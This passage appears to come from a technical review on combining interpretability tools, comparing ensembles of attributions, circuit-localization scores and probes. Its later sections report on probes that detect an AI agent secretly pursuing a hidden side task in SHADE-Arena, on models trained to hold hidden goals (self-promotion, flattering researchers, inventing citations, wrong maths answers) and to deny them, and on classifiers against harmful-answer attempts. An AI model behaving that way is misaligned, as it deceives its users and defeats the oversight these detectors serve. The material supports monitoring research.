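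The combination did best on complexity, where it came first or second in every test of the weighted sum. But that metric depends only on the set of ranks a tool assigns. If no features tie, the ranks are always 1, 2, 3, …, so every tool gets the same score regardless of which features it ranks highest. A good complexity score therefore reflects the pattern of ties and is not evidence of accuracy.

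The formula for combining ranks can matter as much as the weights. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examined a credit model for which LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked features differently. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home, was only eleventh for SHAP, while SHAP's top feature was third for LIME. With equal weights, the 1/rank² rule gives home ownership an average score of 0.50 and SHAP's top feature 0.56. Every other feature scores at most 0.25, because neither tool ranks it first, so home ownership comes second overall. If the user averages the ranks instead, home ownership gets 6 and SHAP's top feature 2, and several other features could rank above home ownership. Under the 1/rank² rule, a high rank from one tool is enough to put a feature near the top, so the rule suits a user who worries more about missing an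 important feature than about including an irrelevant one.

*GRANITE* searches for regions of the data where the explanations agree, instead of averaging them. Outside those regions, the user still has to choose one tool or combine several.

Attribution methods for language models may differ too much in quality for a plain average to work well. *Noiser* (2025) compared ten methods on six language models. On one test, the mean faithfulness score was 5.07 for the paper's own method, 3.01 for the next best, which hides parts of the input, and less than 0.5 for LIME and two attention-based methods. The paper's own method also came first on each of the six models. If those scores are even roughly right, an equal-weight average would include several methods that contribute little but error. The scores need some caution, however, because eight of the ten methods have identical scores, to four decimal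 places, on two models of different sizes, which looks like a copying mistake.

### Averaging over models

Some ensembles average over models, either in addition to tools or instead of them. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) trains a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network on the same data, computes one attribution for each, normalises the attributions and takes their plain average. Features get a low score when the models strongly disagree about their direction, and the paper presents this as an advantage. But if a feature raises the forest's output by 0.5 and lowers the network's by 0.5, the average is zero, which is wrong for both models.

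Such conflicts are common. Across 20 datasets, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* found that 76.8% of pairs of models that made the same prediction differed on at least one of their top three features, and 8.0% shared none of the three. Sampling noise did not cause the disagreement, since the version of SHAP for tree models returned exactly the same scores in all ten runs on the same input.

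Averaging over models makes more sense if the user wants to learn about the data, for example which blood proteins predict obesity. The correct answer is then the same for every model, and each model estimates it imperfectly. Even then, averaging the attributions may be the wrong way to combine the models. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compares averaging attributions with averaging the models' predictions first and then measuring importance on the combined model.

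One of the measures they studied, called LOCO, trains one model with all the features and another without the feature of interest. The feature's importance is the increase in prediction error. If the full model's mean squared error is 4 above the lowest achievable value and the restricted model's is 1 above it, the importance score is 3 too low. Averaging the scores of ten such pairs of models leaves the result about 3 too low, because the excess error lowers every score.

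Averaging the predictions reduces the excess error itself. If that error comes entirely from random differences between the models, it shrinks by the same formula as the variance of an average of correlated tools. With ten models whose predictions correlate at 0.5, 55% of the excess error remains, so the importance score is only 1.65 too low.

Paillard and colleagues tested this on three artificial functions whose relevant features are known. Over 100 random seeds, measuring LOCO on the combined model gave a lower squared error than averaging the separate scores, and it separated relevant from irrelevant features better. Averaging the scores sometimes reduced the variance more, but its remaining bias outweighed that benefit. The gain depends on the measure. The two procedures hardly differed for a measure that compares the same model on original and altered inputs, and they are identical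 for Integrated Gradients because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

Agreement between ensembles is easier to achieve than accuracy. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 neural networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the random starting point. Explanations of two ensembles resembled each other more than explanations of two single networks did. This helps a bank that retrains its model every month and doesn't want its explanations to change for no reason. But larger ensembles would also agree more if all the networks had learned the same wrong relationship.

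### Training-data attribution

Researchers can test attributions to training examples more directly than attributions to input features. They can remove some examples, retrain the model and measure how the output changes. In a common version, they retrain the model on many random subsets of the data, add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset, and check how well these sums correlate with the retrained models' outputs.

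Retraining gives only a close approximation to ground truth. Two models trained on the same subset from different random starting points give different outputs, so the researcher has to average over several training runs. This average measures an example's effect on the models that a training procedure typically produces, which may differ from its effect on the one model that a company has deployed.

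Averaging over models is appropriate when the target is the typical effect, and some attribution methods do it by design. TRAK, a gradient-based method, trains several models and treats each as approximately linear in its parameters. It uses the gradients to estimate how much each training example affected an output, then averages the estimates over the models. Averaging removes error that differs between models, but not error from the linear approximation.

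A made-up example shows how accuracy grows with the number of models. Suppose the true effects have variance 1 across training examples. Each model's estimate adds an error with variance 20 that is independent between models, and an error with variance 1 that all the models share. The average of *M* models' estimates then has a correlation of 1/√(2 + 20/*M*) with the true effects.

| Number of models | Correlation with the true effects |
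|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.67 |
| no limit | 0.71 |

The first few models help most. In this example, going from 20 models to 100 adds 0.09 to the correlation but takes five times as much compute. Each additional model needs its own training run, and the method then computes a gradient for every training example on that model. This may be feasible for a small image classifier, but even one extra training run from scratch is usually impractical for a large language model.

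Making several variants of each trained model takes less compute than training more models. Ley and colleagues did this for input attributions, by adding random noise to the weights or by following paths between two trained models along which performance stays nearly constant. Combining the two methods made explanations up to five times more consistent than a plain ensemble of the same number of trained models did. But variants of one model probably share many of its errors, so ten variants should help less than ten separately trained models. Measuring consistency also doesn't replace the retraining test.

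Combining different kinds of training-data attribution is riskier than averaging one method over several models, because different methods' scores may be almost unrelated, as Schoenegger and Roth found for gradient-based and embedding-based methods. Suppose two methods' scores have the same variance and are completely uncorrelated. If each correlates with the retraining effects at 0.3, their average correlates at 0.42, which is better than either alone. If one correlates at 0.3 and the other not at all, the average correlates at only 0.21, so it is better to use the first method alone. The two methods' scores are uncorrelated with each other in both cases, so the user can tell which case applies only by comparing the scores with results from retrained models.

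## Combining circuit-localization scores

Researchers can test a circuit by disabling the rest of the model and checking whether the circuit still does the task. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, uses this test to score circuit-localization tools. Later that year, a team used MIB to test combinations of these tools. Their best combination beat the best single baseline on one of the benchmark's two scores and tied it on the other. Most of the gain came from adding a better tool, and averaging contributed less.

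### How the benchmark scores a circuit

The MIB benchmark treats a language model as a graph. The nodes are mainly the attention heads and MLP blocks in each layer, and each edge carries the output of one node to a later one. A localization method scores every edge, and MIB keeps the top-ranked edges, up to a fixed share of the total, as the circuit.

Each prompt has a counterfactual partner with a different right answer. For example, "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" should continue with "Anna", and a version with the names swapped should continue with "Tom". The benchmark runs the model on the first prompt but fills every edge outside the circuit with its activation from the second. Let *m* be the strength of the model's preference for "Anna" over "Tom". The circuit's faithfulness is

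*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty circuit)) / (*m*(full model) − *m*(empty circuit)),

where an empty circuit means that every edge carries the counterfactual activation. If *m* is 4 for the full model and −4 for the empty circuit, a circuit with an *m* of 2 has a faithfulness of 0.75. A circuit with an *m* of 8 has a faithfulness of 1.5. This can happen because the full model also contains edges that push against the right answer, and the circuit may leave them out.

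Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe the two scores in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. Both cover circuits with 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness, *f*, against circuit size. This amounts to a weighted average of *f*, and higher is better. The circuit-model difference (CMD) is the same kind of average of |1 − *f*|, so lower is better and zero is perfect. If two equally weighted circuits have faithfulness of 0.5 and 1.5, the CPR is 1 and the CMD is 0.5, because the shortfall and the overshoot cancel only in the CPR. Arad and colleagues suggest CPR for finding components that help the model do the task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including undesirable behaviour.

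CPR is the average of *f* and CMD is the average of |1 − *f*|, so CMD can't be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1. A set of circuits with a CPR of 1.83 must therefore have a CMD of at least 0.83. Published results pair CPRs near 1.8 with CMDs near 0.03 for the same tool, so the two scores must describe different circuits. The benchmark probably ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD.

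Large circuits dominate both scores. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out this flaw for CPR. In its version of the formula, the circuit with half the edges gets 40% of the weight, while all the circuits with 1% of the edges or fewer together get 1.4%. Even a random ordering of the edges gets a CPR of about 0.25.

### Four ways to score an edge

Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to edges, multiplying each change in activation by a gradient. Two variants average the gradient over several points. EAP-IG-inputs uses points between the two prompts' input embeddings (the vectors that represent their words), and EAP-IG-activations uses points between two values of an internal activation. All three methods estimate the exact effect of patching an edge, in the same units, so a user can average their scores without normalising them.

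Edge pruning gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1, the edge carries its own activation; at 0, it carries the counterfactual activation; in between, it carries a mixture of the two. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the output close to the full model's, while a second term in the training objective pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. Because the masks change together, edge pruning can take interactions between edges into account, unlike patching one edge at a time. But it takes far more computation than EAP and has many settings to tune.

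### Three ensembles

The BlackboxNLP workshop ran a competition on MIB in 2025, and the organisers scored each team's circuits on a private test set. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) entered three ensembles, described in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*.

The parallel ensemble gives each edge the mean of its three EAP scores. The team also tried a weighted average, the maximum and the minimum. They report that the mean worked best but give no scores for the other rules. They left out another method, information flow routes, because it was clearly weaker than EAP-IG-inputs.

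The sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG-inputs to initialize the masks for edge pruning. It ranks the edges in each layer by the absolute value of their EAP-IG-inputs scores and converts the ranks into starting mask values, so that higher-ranked edges are more likely to stay. Edge pruning then trains the masks for 1,000 steps. Masks have no sign, so the last step assigns one to each edge, either by copying the sign of its EAP-IG-inputs score or by checking whether strengthening the edge would help the task.

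The hybrid ensemble takes the plain mean of all four sets of scores: the three from EAP and the one from the sequential ensemble.

Mondorf and colleagues tested the ensembles with GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B on the names task, and with Qwen alone on multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt contains the answer. The table gives CPR on the private test set for each of these three model-task pairs, then the averages of both scores.

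| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Qwen, multiple choice | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (best baseline) | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Parallel | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Sequential | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

The hybrid's average CPR is 15% higher than the baseline's, and about three quarters of that gain comes from GPT-2. At two decimal places, the hybrid ties with EAP-IG-inputs on CMD, although Mondorf and colleagues report that the hybrid's is the lowest. The baseline has a slightly lower CMD on both names tasks (0.02 against 0.03 on GPT-2, and 0.01 against 0.02 on Qwen), while the hybrid does better on multiple choice (0.04 against 0.05).

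### Where the gain came from

The sequential ensemble takes its final scores from edge pruning, so it is effectively a single tool with a good starting point. It accounts for 0.16 of the hybrid's 0.24 gain in CPR, and averaging it with the three EAP tools added the other 0.08. Mondorf and colleagues don't report edge pruning without that starting point, so their results can't show how much it helped.

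The parallel ensemble has the same average CPR as the baseline, as expected if the tools' errors are strongly correlated. The three tools are versions of the same approximation, so they may count as little more than one independent tool. But the average includes gains of 0.22 and 0.15 on the names tasks and a loss of 0.36 on multiple choice. Correlated errors alone would not explain a loss that large, so the tools' unequal quality probably matters too.

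The individual tools' scores support this. Arad and colleagues list them as private-test results, but their figures for EAP-IG-inputs match Mondorf and colleagues' public-test figures. The next table therefore compares the tools' scores with the parallel ensemble's public-test CPR.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Qwen, names | Qwen, multiple choice | Average CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
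| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 1.55 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 | 1.41 |
| Mean score of the three tools | 1.62 | 1.17 | 0.93 | 1.24 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.06 | 1.83 | 0.99 | 1.63 |

On both names tasks, the ensemble beat the two best tools, which were about equally good, even though plain EAP did no better than a random ordering on Qwen. On multiple choice, EAP-IG-inputs was well ahead, but the ensemble gave two thirds of the weight to weaker tools. Overall, the ensemble beat the typical tool by 0.39 and the best one by only 0.08. Mondorf and colleagues could not reproduce the baselines exactly and advise caution about the public scores, so the 0.08 difference may not be real.

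EAP-IG-activations had the best CMD of the three tools, averaging 0.03 on the public test. The hybrid ensemble also averaged 0.03 and the parallel ensemble averaged 0.05, so neither clearly beat the best single tool.

The multiple-choice results are also noisy, because each test set has only 50 questions. The sequential ensemble's score rose from 0.99 on the public set to 1.16 on the private set, while the parallel ensemble's fell from 0.99 to 0.79. The hybrid beat the baseline by 0.04 on the private set, which is much smaller than those changes.

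The hybrid's gain is hard to attribute to an independent fourth tool for two further reasons. On both Qwen tasks, edge pruning took its signs and starting values from EAP-IG-inputs, so any sign errors carried over. The team also tuned ten edge-pruning settings separately for each pair on validation data, choosing the combination with the lowest CMD minus CPR, the same two scores that the competition used. They did not tune the baseline this way.

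The hybrid's equal weights may not give the methods equal influence either. EAP scores are estimated effects on the model's preference, while edge pruning's masks run from 0 to 1. Adding a sign to a mask does not put it on the EAP scale, so the method with the larger numbers has more influence. On the names task with Qwen, the hybrid's CPR and CMD matched the parallel ensemble's to two decimal places on both test sets, so edge pruning may have had almost no influence there. On GPT-2, the hybrid's CPR was much closer to the sequential ensemble's.

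Mondorf and colleagues did not measure how strongly the tools' errors correlate, although exact patching on a small model would allow this for the three EAP tools.

### A higher CPR is not a smaller measurement error

Arad and colleagues also report the CPR of exact edge patching, which is 2.30 on GPT-2, 1.21 on Qwen's names task and 0.85 on Qwen's multiple-choice task. EAP-IG-inputs only approximates exact patching, yet it scores higher on both Qwen tasks. CPR therefore can't measure how accurately a tool estimates the effects of single edges. An ensemble could raise its CPR while estimating those effects less accurately, or the reverse.

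CPR measures whether the chosen edges together produce the right answer. The squared-error guarantee for averages doesn't cover this, because CPR depends only on how the scores rank the edges, and a small change in the averaged scores can move an edge into or out of the circuit.

One test in the benchmark, InterpBench, uses small models that researchers trained to contain a specified circuit, so a tool's edges can be checked against the correct ones. EAP-IG-activations scored 0.81 on this test, and a random ordering scored 0.44. EAP-IG-inputs, the best single baseline by CPR, scored 0.71, the lowest of the five EAP versions that Arad and colleagues list. None of the ensembles has an InterpBench score, so it is unknown whether they identify the correct edges more often than a single tool does.

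Arad and colleagues, who organised the competition, write that ensembling "may be an accessible and fruitful line of work" for circuit discovery. They conclude that there is no clear winner, because the best method seems to depend on the metric. They did not compare how much computation the entries needed, which matters because the hybrid requires training and tuning for every task.

Nikankin and colleagues' rival entry in the competition used repeated measurements from one tool. They recalculated edge scores on resampled training data, discarded edges whose sign kept changing, and controlled the balance of positive and negative edges in the circuit. Their CMD was lower than the hybrid's on both names tasks (0.02 and 0.01) but twice the hybrid's on multiple choice (0.08). Their CPR was lower on all three pairs.

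### A single tool with a much higher CPR

Matryoshka attribution (Arora et al., 2026) learns one score per edge by gradient descent, as edge pruning does, but without a fixed target size. Each training step draws a random number *k*, turns the scores into masks that add up to *k*, runs the model with the masked edges, and adjusts the scores to make the right answer more likely. Since *k* changes at every step, the scores have to work for circuits of every size, and each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

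Arora and colleagues report that the method leads the MIB leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. They did not test the hybrid ensemble as a baseline. It is also unlikely to be the runner-up, because it averaged 1.83 and was submitted for only three of the benchmark's pairs.

Matryoshka attribution scored 10.59, 4.03 and 7.24 on the validation set for those three pairs. Its average of 7.29 is about four times the hybrid's average on the private test set. This comparison is indirect, but the two sets are probably similar in difficulty, since EAP-IG-inputs averaged 1.60 on one and 1.59 on the other. The comparison favours Matryoshka attribution a little, because Arora and colleagues tuned their settings on the validation set.

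Their results for edge pruning alone are more relevant to the value of averaging. Trained for 5,000 steps without a warm start from EAP, edge pruning scored 3.17, 2.21 and 3.44 on the same pairs, and its average of 2.94 is also well above the hybrid's. With the same caution about test sets, this suggests that training edge pruning for longer would have raised CPR more than averaging it with the other three methods did.

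These scores are far above 1, the value for a circuit that behaves like the full model. A CPR of 10.59 means that, on average, the circuits shift the model's preference more than ten times as far as the full model does. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which proposes a competing method, attributes most of Matryoshka attribution's CPR lead on MIB to this overshoot. On that paper's own tasks, Matryoshka attribution had the highest CPR and the worst CMD of the methods compared.

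Arora and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness has no upper limit, and they propose a second measure, compactness. It counts how often a circuit still prefers the right answer, regardless of how strongly, and gives small circuits much more weight than CPR does. For edges, averaged over all 12 pairs on the validation set, compactness was 0.83 for the standard version of Matryoshka attribution, 0.56 for edge pruning and 0.93 for EAP-IG-inputs. A version of Matryoshka attribution that trains more often on small circuits reached 0.92. The best single tool therefore depends on the measure, because the standard version of Matryoshka attribution easily beats EAP-IG-inputs on CPR but scores lower on compactness.

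The same paper tests one kind of combination, using whole nodes instead of edges. Ordinary mask-learning tools such as edge pruning target one circuit size per training run, so Arora and colleagues trained them at several sizes and used the run that matched the size of each circuit in the benchmark. This method selects between runs instead of averaging them. Combining runs this way cut Matryoshka attribution's average CPR lead from 0.44 to 0.21 over a node version of edge pruning, and from 0.59 to 0.21 over a simpler mask-learning tool. The combined runs took about 50 times as much computation as Matryoshka attribution.

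Arora and colleagues also compared how the tools rank a model's nodes. The stronger tools gave rankings similar to those from Matryoshka attribution. The weaker gradient-based tools ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka attribution did and differed from it mainly on MLP blocks. If the weaker tools give the same MLP blocks the wrong scores, averaging those scores would preserve the error, but the rankings alone don't show whether they do.

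## Combining probes with each other and with other detectors

Training a probe requires labelled examples, and researchers can hold some of them out to measure the errors of several probes and of their average. They can rarely do this for attributions or circuits. But a probe's labelled examples are often simpler than the cases it will later run on, so the combination that does best on the examples may not do best on those cases.

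Studies of probes usually report an AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example, such as a false statement, than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose several probes each have an AUROC of 0.90, and their scores are normally distributed with the same variance for true and false statements. The table shows the AUROC of their plain average. Error correlation is the correlation between two probes' scores among statements that are all true or all false.

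| Error correlation | Average of two probes | Average of six probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.965 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.931 | 0.953 |
| 0.8 | 0.912 | 0.920 |
| 0.9 | 0.906 | 0.910 |

### Which errors probes share

In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so neighbouring layers hold much the same information. Probes on neighbouring layers therefore probably make many of the same mistakes, more than probes on distant layers do. Averaging over layers also removes the need to find the best one, whose position varies. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, trained linear probes on every layer of several small models to detect a wrong intermediate result in an arithmetic problem. The best layer was 39% of the way through one model and 64% of the way through another.

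Different random seeds add little variety to linear probes. Logistic regression, the usual training method, normally has one best solution, so long training runs from different starting points reach nearly the same one. Small neural networks used as probes can reach different solutions, and averaging over seeds removes some of that variation. Averaging doesn't remove errors that come from the training examples, because every seed uses the same ones.

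Probes trained on different datasets should share fewer errors, unless the datasets have the same flaw. For example, the labels in all of them may not match what the user wants to know. Goel and colleagues' best-layer probes detected a wrong intermediate result with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, but they were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. Averaging more probes trained on the same labels might further improve detection of wrong intermediate results, but would probably do little to help predict wrong final answers.

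A classifier that reads only the text can't use the model's activations, so its errors are more likely to differ from a probe's. The two may still share errors if they are trained on the same labelled transcripts.

### Averaging separate probes or training one on all layers

A user can train one probe per layer and average the probes' scores, or train a single probe on the activations from all layers together. The single probe can use relations between layers that an average misses.

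Suppose one number in layer 10 equals *y* + *n*, where *y* is 1 for a false statement and −1 for a true one, and *n* is normally distributed noise from the topic, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One number in layer 20 equals *n* alone. A probe on layer 10 has an AUROC of 0.92. A probe on layer 20 does no better than chance, because *n* is unrelated to *y*, so averaging the two probes doesn't help. A joint probe can subtract the second number from the first, which leaves exactly *y* and gives an AUROC of 1. The negative weights described earlier work in the same way.

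The subtraction depends on a stable relation between the layers. If the disturbance in layer 20 is three times as strong in new data, the joint probe's score becomes *y* − 2*n* and its AUROC falls to 0.76, while the probe on layer 10 stays at 0.92. With six layers of 4,096 activations each, a joint linear probe must also fit 24,577 parameters together, while each separate probe fits 4,097. Averaging separate probes may therefore be safer when labelled examples are scarce.

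### Six layers in *Telling FIBS*

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared both approaches on nine language models. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and labelled each by whether it contains a statement the model has reason to believe is false. They trained four kinds of probe on the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth.

Two of these average separate probes, one per layer. The linear ensemble uses linear probes, and the MLP ensemble uses small neural networks. The other two use all six layers jointly. The EFC probe joins the layers' activations into one list and summarises their average and how they vary together over the text. The axial probe is a small transformer that passes information between words and between layers.

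The two ensembles include only layers whose probe has a training loss below 0.6. A probe that always outputs 50% has a loss of 0.69, so the rule removes only layers where the probe has learned almost nothing. All six layers passed in every final ensemble, the worst with a loss of 0.51, so in practice each ensemble was a plain average of all six. The rule used only training data, so the test results could not influence the choice of layers. In the example with the disturbance *n*, the rule would discard layer 20, even though a joint probe depends on it.

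Each score also combines two readings from the same probe. The researchers add a question to the transcript, such as whether the assistant did anything the user had not asked for, and run the probe once with the answer "No." and once with "Yes." They then subtract the reading for the truthful answer from the reading for the lie. This removes any error that the context adds equally to both readings, while averaging them would keep that error.

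The main test used SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office tasks in which an AI agent works for a user and, in half the runs, also follows instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The probes had to flag every step from the start of the side task onwards. On the larger models, the AUROCs of the four probes were within 0.05 of each other, except on Kimi K3, where both joint probes scored 0.98, the MLP ensemble 0.94 and the linear ensemble 0.89.

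The differences are larger when the user can tolerate few false alarms. The next table shows the percentage of side-task steps that each probe flagged on four of the nine models, at a threshold that flags 1% of innocent steps.

| Model | Linear ensemble | MLP ensemble | Axial | EFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 18.7 | 23.2 | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 16.1 | 28.6 | 38.6 | 32.9 |
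| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6 | 39.2 | 29.9 | 29.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.4 | 30.5 | 61.2 | 64.5 |

A joint probe did best on seven of the nine models, the MLP ensemble did best on Nemotron-3 Nano, and the linear ensemble did best on Nemotron-3 Ultra. The joint probes read every word of the last question and answer, while the ensembles read only one position at the end, so some of the joint probes' advantage over averaging may come from the extra words rather than from joint training.

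The number of parameters doesn't explain the gap on Kimi K3, where the MLP ensemble has more (11.0 million) than the axial probe (8.1 million) or EFC (5.5 million). Tuning may explain part of it. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the training settings using another model, and on Kimi K3 better settings would have raised the average AUROC of the single-layer neural networks from 0.917 to 0.946 on held-out transcripts. They also expect that higher learning rates than they tried would improve both ensembles.

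### Results on unfamiliar data

The probes for Nemotron-3 Ultra ranked differently on different datasets. On held-out transcripts from the training collection, both joint probes had an AUROC of 0.998, while the six linear probes averaged 0.969 individually. Anyone choosing or weighting probes by these results would have favoured the joint probes. But in SHADE-Arena, the linear ensemble caught about 50% more steps than either joint probe. The weighting methods described earlier assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones, but probes are often used on cases that don't.

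A shift in the data can also make a threshold inaccurate even when the ranking remains good. On politically sensitive questions, all four probes separated Kimi K3's false answers from its truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98. But with thresholds set to flag 5% of honest transcripts in the training collection, the axial and EFC probes flagged every false answer, while the MLP ensemble flagged 43% and the linear ensemble 17%. The linear ensemble ranked the answers almost correctly but scored most of the false ones too low, and averaging over layers doesn't remove a bias that the layers share. A few labelled answers of the new type would be enough to correct the threshold.

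The joint probes had the opposite fault in another test. A hint led the model to change its answer to a multiple-choice question, and the probe had to detect when the model falsely denied that the hint had mattered. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, the axial and EFC probes flagged 20% to 97% of honest answers as lies. On the larger models, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the lies and flagged at most 7% of honest answers. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning from the transcript, neither probe caught more than 42% of the lies on any model.

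It is harder to establish whether averaging six layers beats the best single layer. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared single-layer linear probes with the axial probe on seven models with hidden goals. The median AUROC was 0.74 on the worst of the four deeper layers, 0.86 on the best and 0.94 for the axial probe. The axial probe beat the best layer even though the researchers used the test results to identify that layer. On one model, however, the best layer scored 0.79 and the axial probe 0.70. They did not test the linear ensemble in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether averaging would have scored closer to 0.86 or to 0.74.

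The variety of training data mattered less than its quantity. When the researchers trained probes on only 3,000 transcripts, the results varied widely depending on which sources the transcripts came from. Averaging several such probes would probably remove some of that variation. With 39,000 transcripts, using 28 sources instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. Increasing the training set from 39,000 transcripts to all 152,980 improved all four probes on each of the three largest models, and nine of the twelve gains were statistically clear. A user who has several training sets with compatible labels can therefore pool them and train one probe instead of averaging separate probes.

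### Combining layers in image models

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation without Generation*, studied small add-on files that specialise an image-generation model in one kind of content. Without generating any images, they wanted to detect files made for producing child sexual abuse material, since even attempting to generate such images is illegal in many places. They run random noise through the modified model, record the activations of several layers, average them over many noise samples and train a classifier on the averages. Authorised organisations held the illegal files.

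The method worked less well without an ensemble over layers. The researchers tried four ways of combining the layers on three model architectures:

- training one linear classifier on all the layers' activations
- averaging the probabilities from one classifier per layer
- a weighted average of the same probabilities
- stacking

The best rule depended on the architecture, but the differences between rules were marginal, so joint training and a plain average did about equally well here, unlike on Kimi K3.

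The researchers fitted the weights and the stacking model on separate validation data, but this doesn't prevent bias from choosing among the four rules by test score. If four rules are equally good and their test scores differ only by independent noise, the best score will be too high by about one standard deviation of that noise, on average. The bias is probably smaller here because the rules share the same layers and test files. A plain average, which needs no fitting, would avoid most of the problem.

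The test was also too small to distinguish good rules from slightly better ones. The combined classifier found every illegal file, but there were only 18 for one architecture, 34 for another and 74 for the third. Finding 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15%, at 95% confidence. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the results as evidence that the classes can be separated, and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

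For one of the architectures, combining probes was more clearly necessary, because detecting files that changed only the text encoder, the part of the model that processes the written prompt, required probes on both the text encoder and the image-generating part. The two probes cover different cases, so one can give a correct result when the other has nothing to measure.

The same study also compared two detectors on public files with and without adult content. A classifier on the raw weights had an AUROC of 0.920, and the activation probe had 0.924. The weight classifier relied partly on the size of the changes to the weights, which happened to differ between the two groups. After the researchers removed that difference without changing what the files do, the weight classifier's AUROC fell to 0.832, while the activation probe's was 0.943. Someone using the original files to decide how much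 each detector should count in a combined score would have given them nearly equal shares. Several classifiers trained on the same raw weights could all have relied on the same difference in size.

### A probe and a text classifier

The clearest gain over the best single detector comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic paper that combined detectors of harmful exchanges between users and a language model. One detector was a linear probe on all the layers of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4. The other two were separate language models that read the text of the exchange, one small and the other about a third of its size. The researchers tested the detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to obtain harmful answers, and set each detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations.

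The probe alone missed fewer harmful exchanges than the smaller text classifier and nearly as few as the larger one. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's gave the best result, substantially better than either alone. Averaging the two text classifiers' scores gave only a modest improvement.

The researchers chose the mixing weight for each pair on the test set itself. A combination tuned this way can't score worse than the better detector on that set, even if it would do worse on new data. But the tuning probably contributed little to the main result, because equal weights were close to the best for the probe and the larger classifier. The version Anthropic built for production weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45.

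Cunningham and colleagues attribute the larger gain to more independent errors. The scores of the probe and the larger text classifier had a lower rank correlation than the scores of the two text classifiers. These correlations are between predictions, not errors, so the text classifiers' agreement may partly reflect cases that both judged correctly.

The probe was also a better detector than the smaller text classifier, so the pair that included it would have done better even if its errors had been no more independent. The comparison can't show how much of the difference between the pairs came from the probe's quality and how much from the independence of its errors.

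The linear probe is also an example of joint training. Its input was the concatenated activations of all layers, and it missed about 1.4% of harmful exchanges. Every version that used fewer layers did worse. This supports using many layers, but the experiment didn't compare the joint probe with an average of separate single-layer probes.

In a further test, the researchers ran the probe on every exchange, and ran the larger text classifier and averaged the two scores only when the probe's score passed a threshold. This outperformed the text classifier alone while using about a hundredth of the compute. If the probe wrongly scores an exchange below the threshold, however, the classifier never runs on it and can't correct the error.

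### When every detector misses the same lies

A text classifier helps less when the text doesn't show whether a statement is a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight versions of one language model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial can be a lie from one version and true from another, but a text classifier has to give both the same score. If a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on such denials and the text classifier's score is unrelated noise with the same spread, a plain average of the two lowers the AUROC to 0.88.

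The researchers compared the axial probe with two other methods of detecting these lies, an activation oracle and a self-report score. An activation oracle is a copy of the language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The self-report score measures how much more likely the model is to admit a lie than to deny it when asked whether it answered truthfully. The table gives the percentage of lies each method caught with its threshold set to flag at most 2% of honest denials.

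| Hidden behaviour | Activation oracle | Axial probe | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends one cloud provider | 99 | 94 | 89 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 92 | 48 | 74 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 88 | 25 | 61 |
| Promotes itself in comparisons | 44 | 17 | 43 |
| Deflects requests that would harm animals | 42 | 50 | 35 |
| Invents citations | 31 | 37 | 28 |
| Flatters certain researchers | 13 | 42 | 7 |
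| Answers maths questions wrongly in English | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The oracle was the best of the three on four behaviours and the probe on three, so neither is a safe choice for someone who doesn't know which behaviour to expect. Across the eight behaviours, the oracle's success rates correlate at 0.98 with those of the self-report score and at 0.58 with those of the probe. These correlations come from only eight behaviours and compare success rates, not errors on single denials, but they suggest that the probe would add more to the oracle than the self-report score would. This is plausible because the oracle and the self-report score both depend on the same language model answering a question, while the probe does not.

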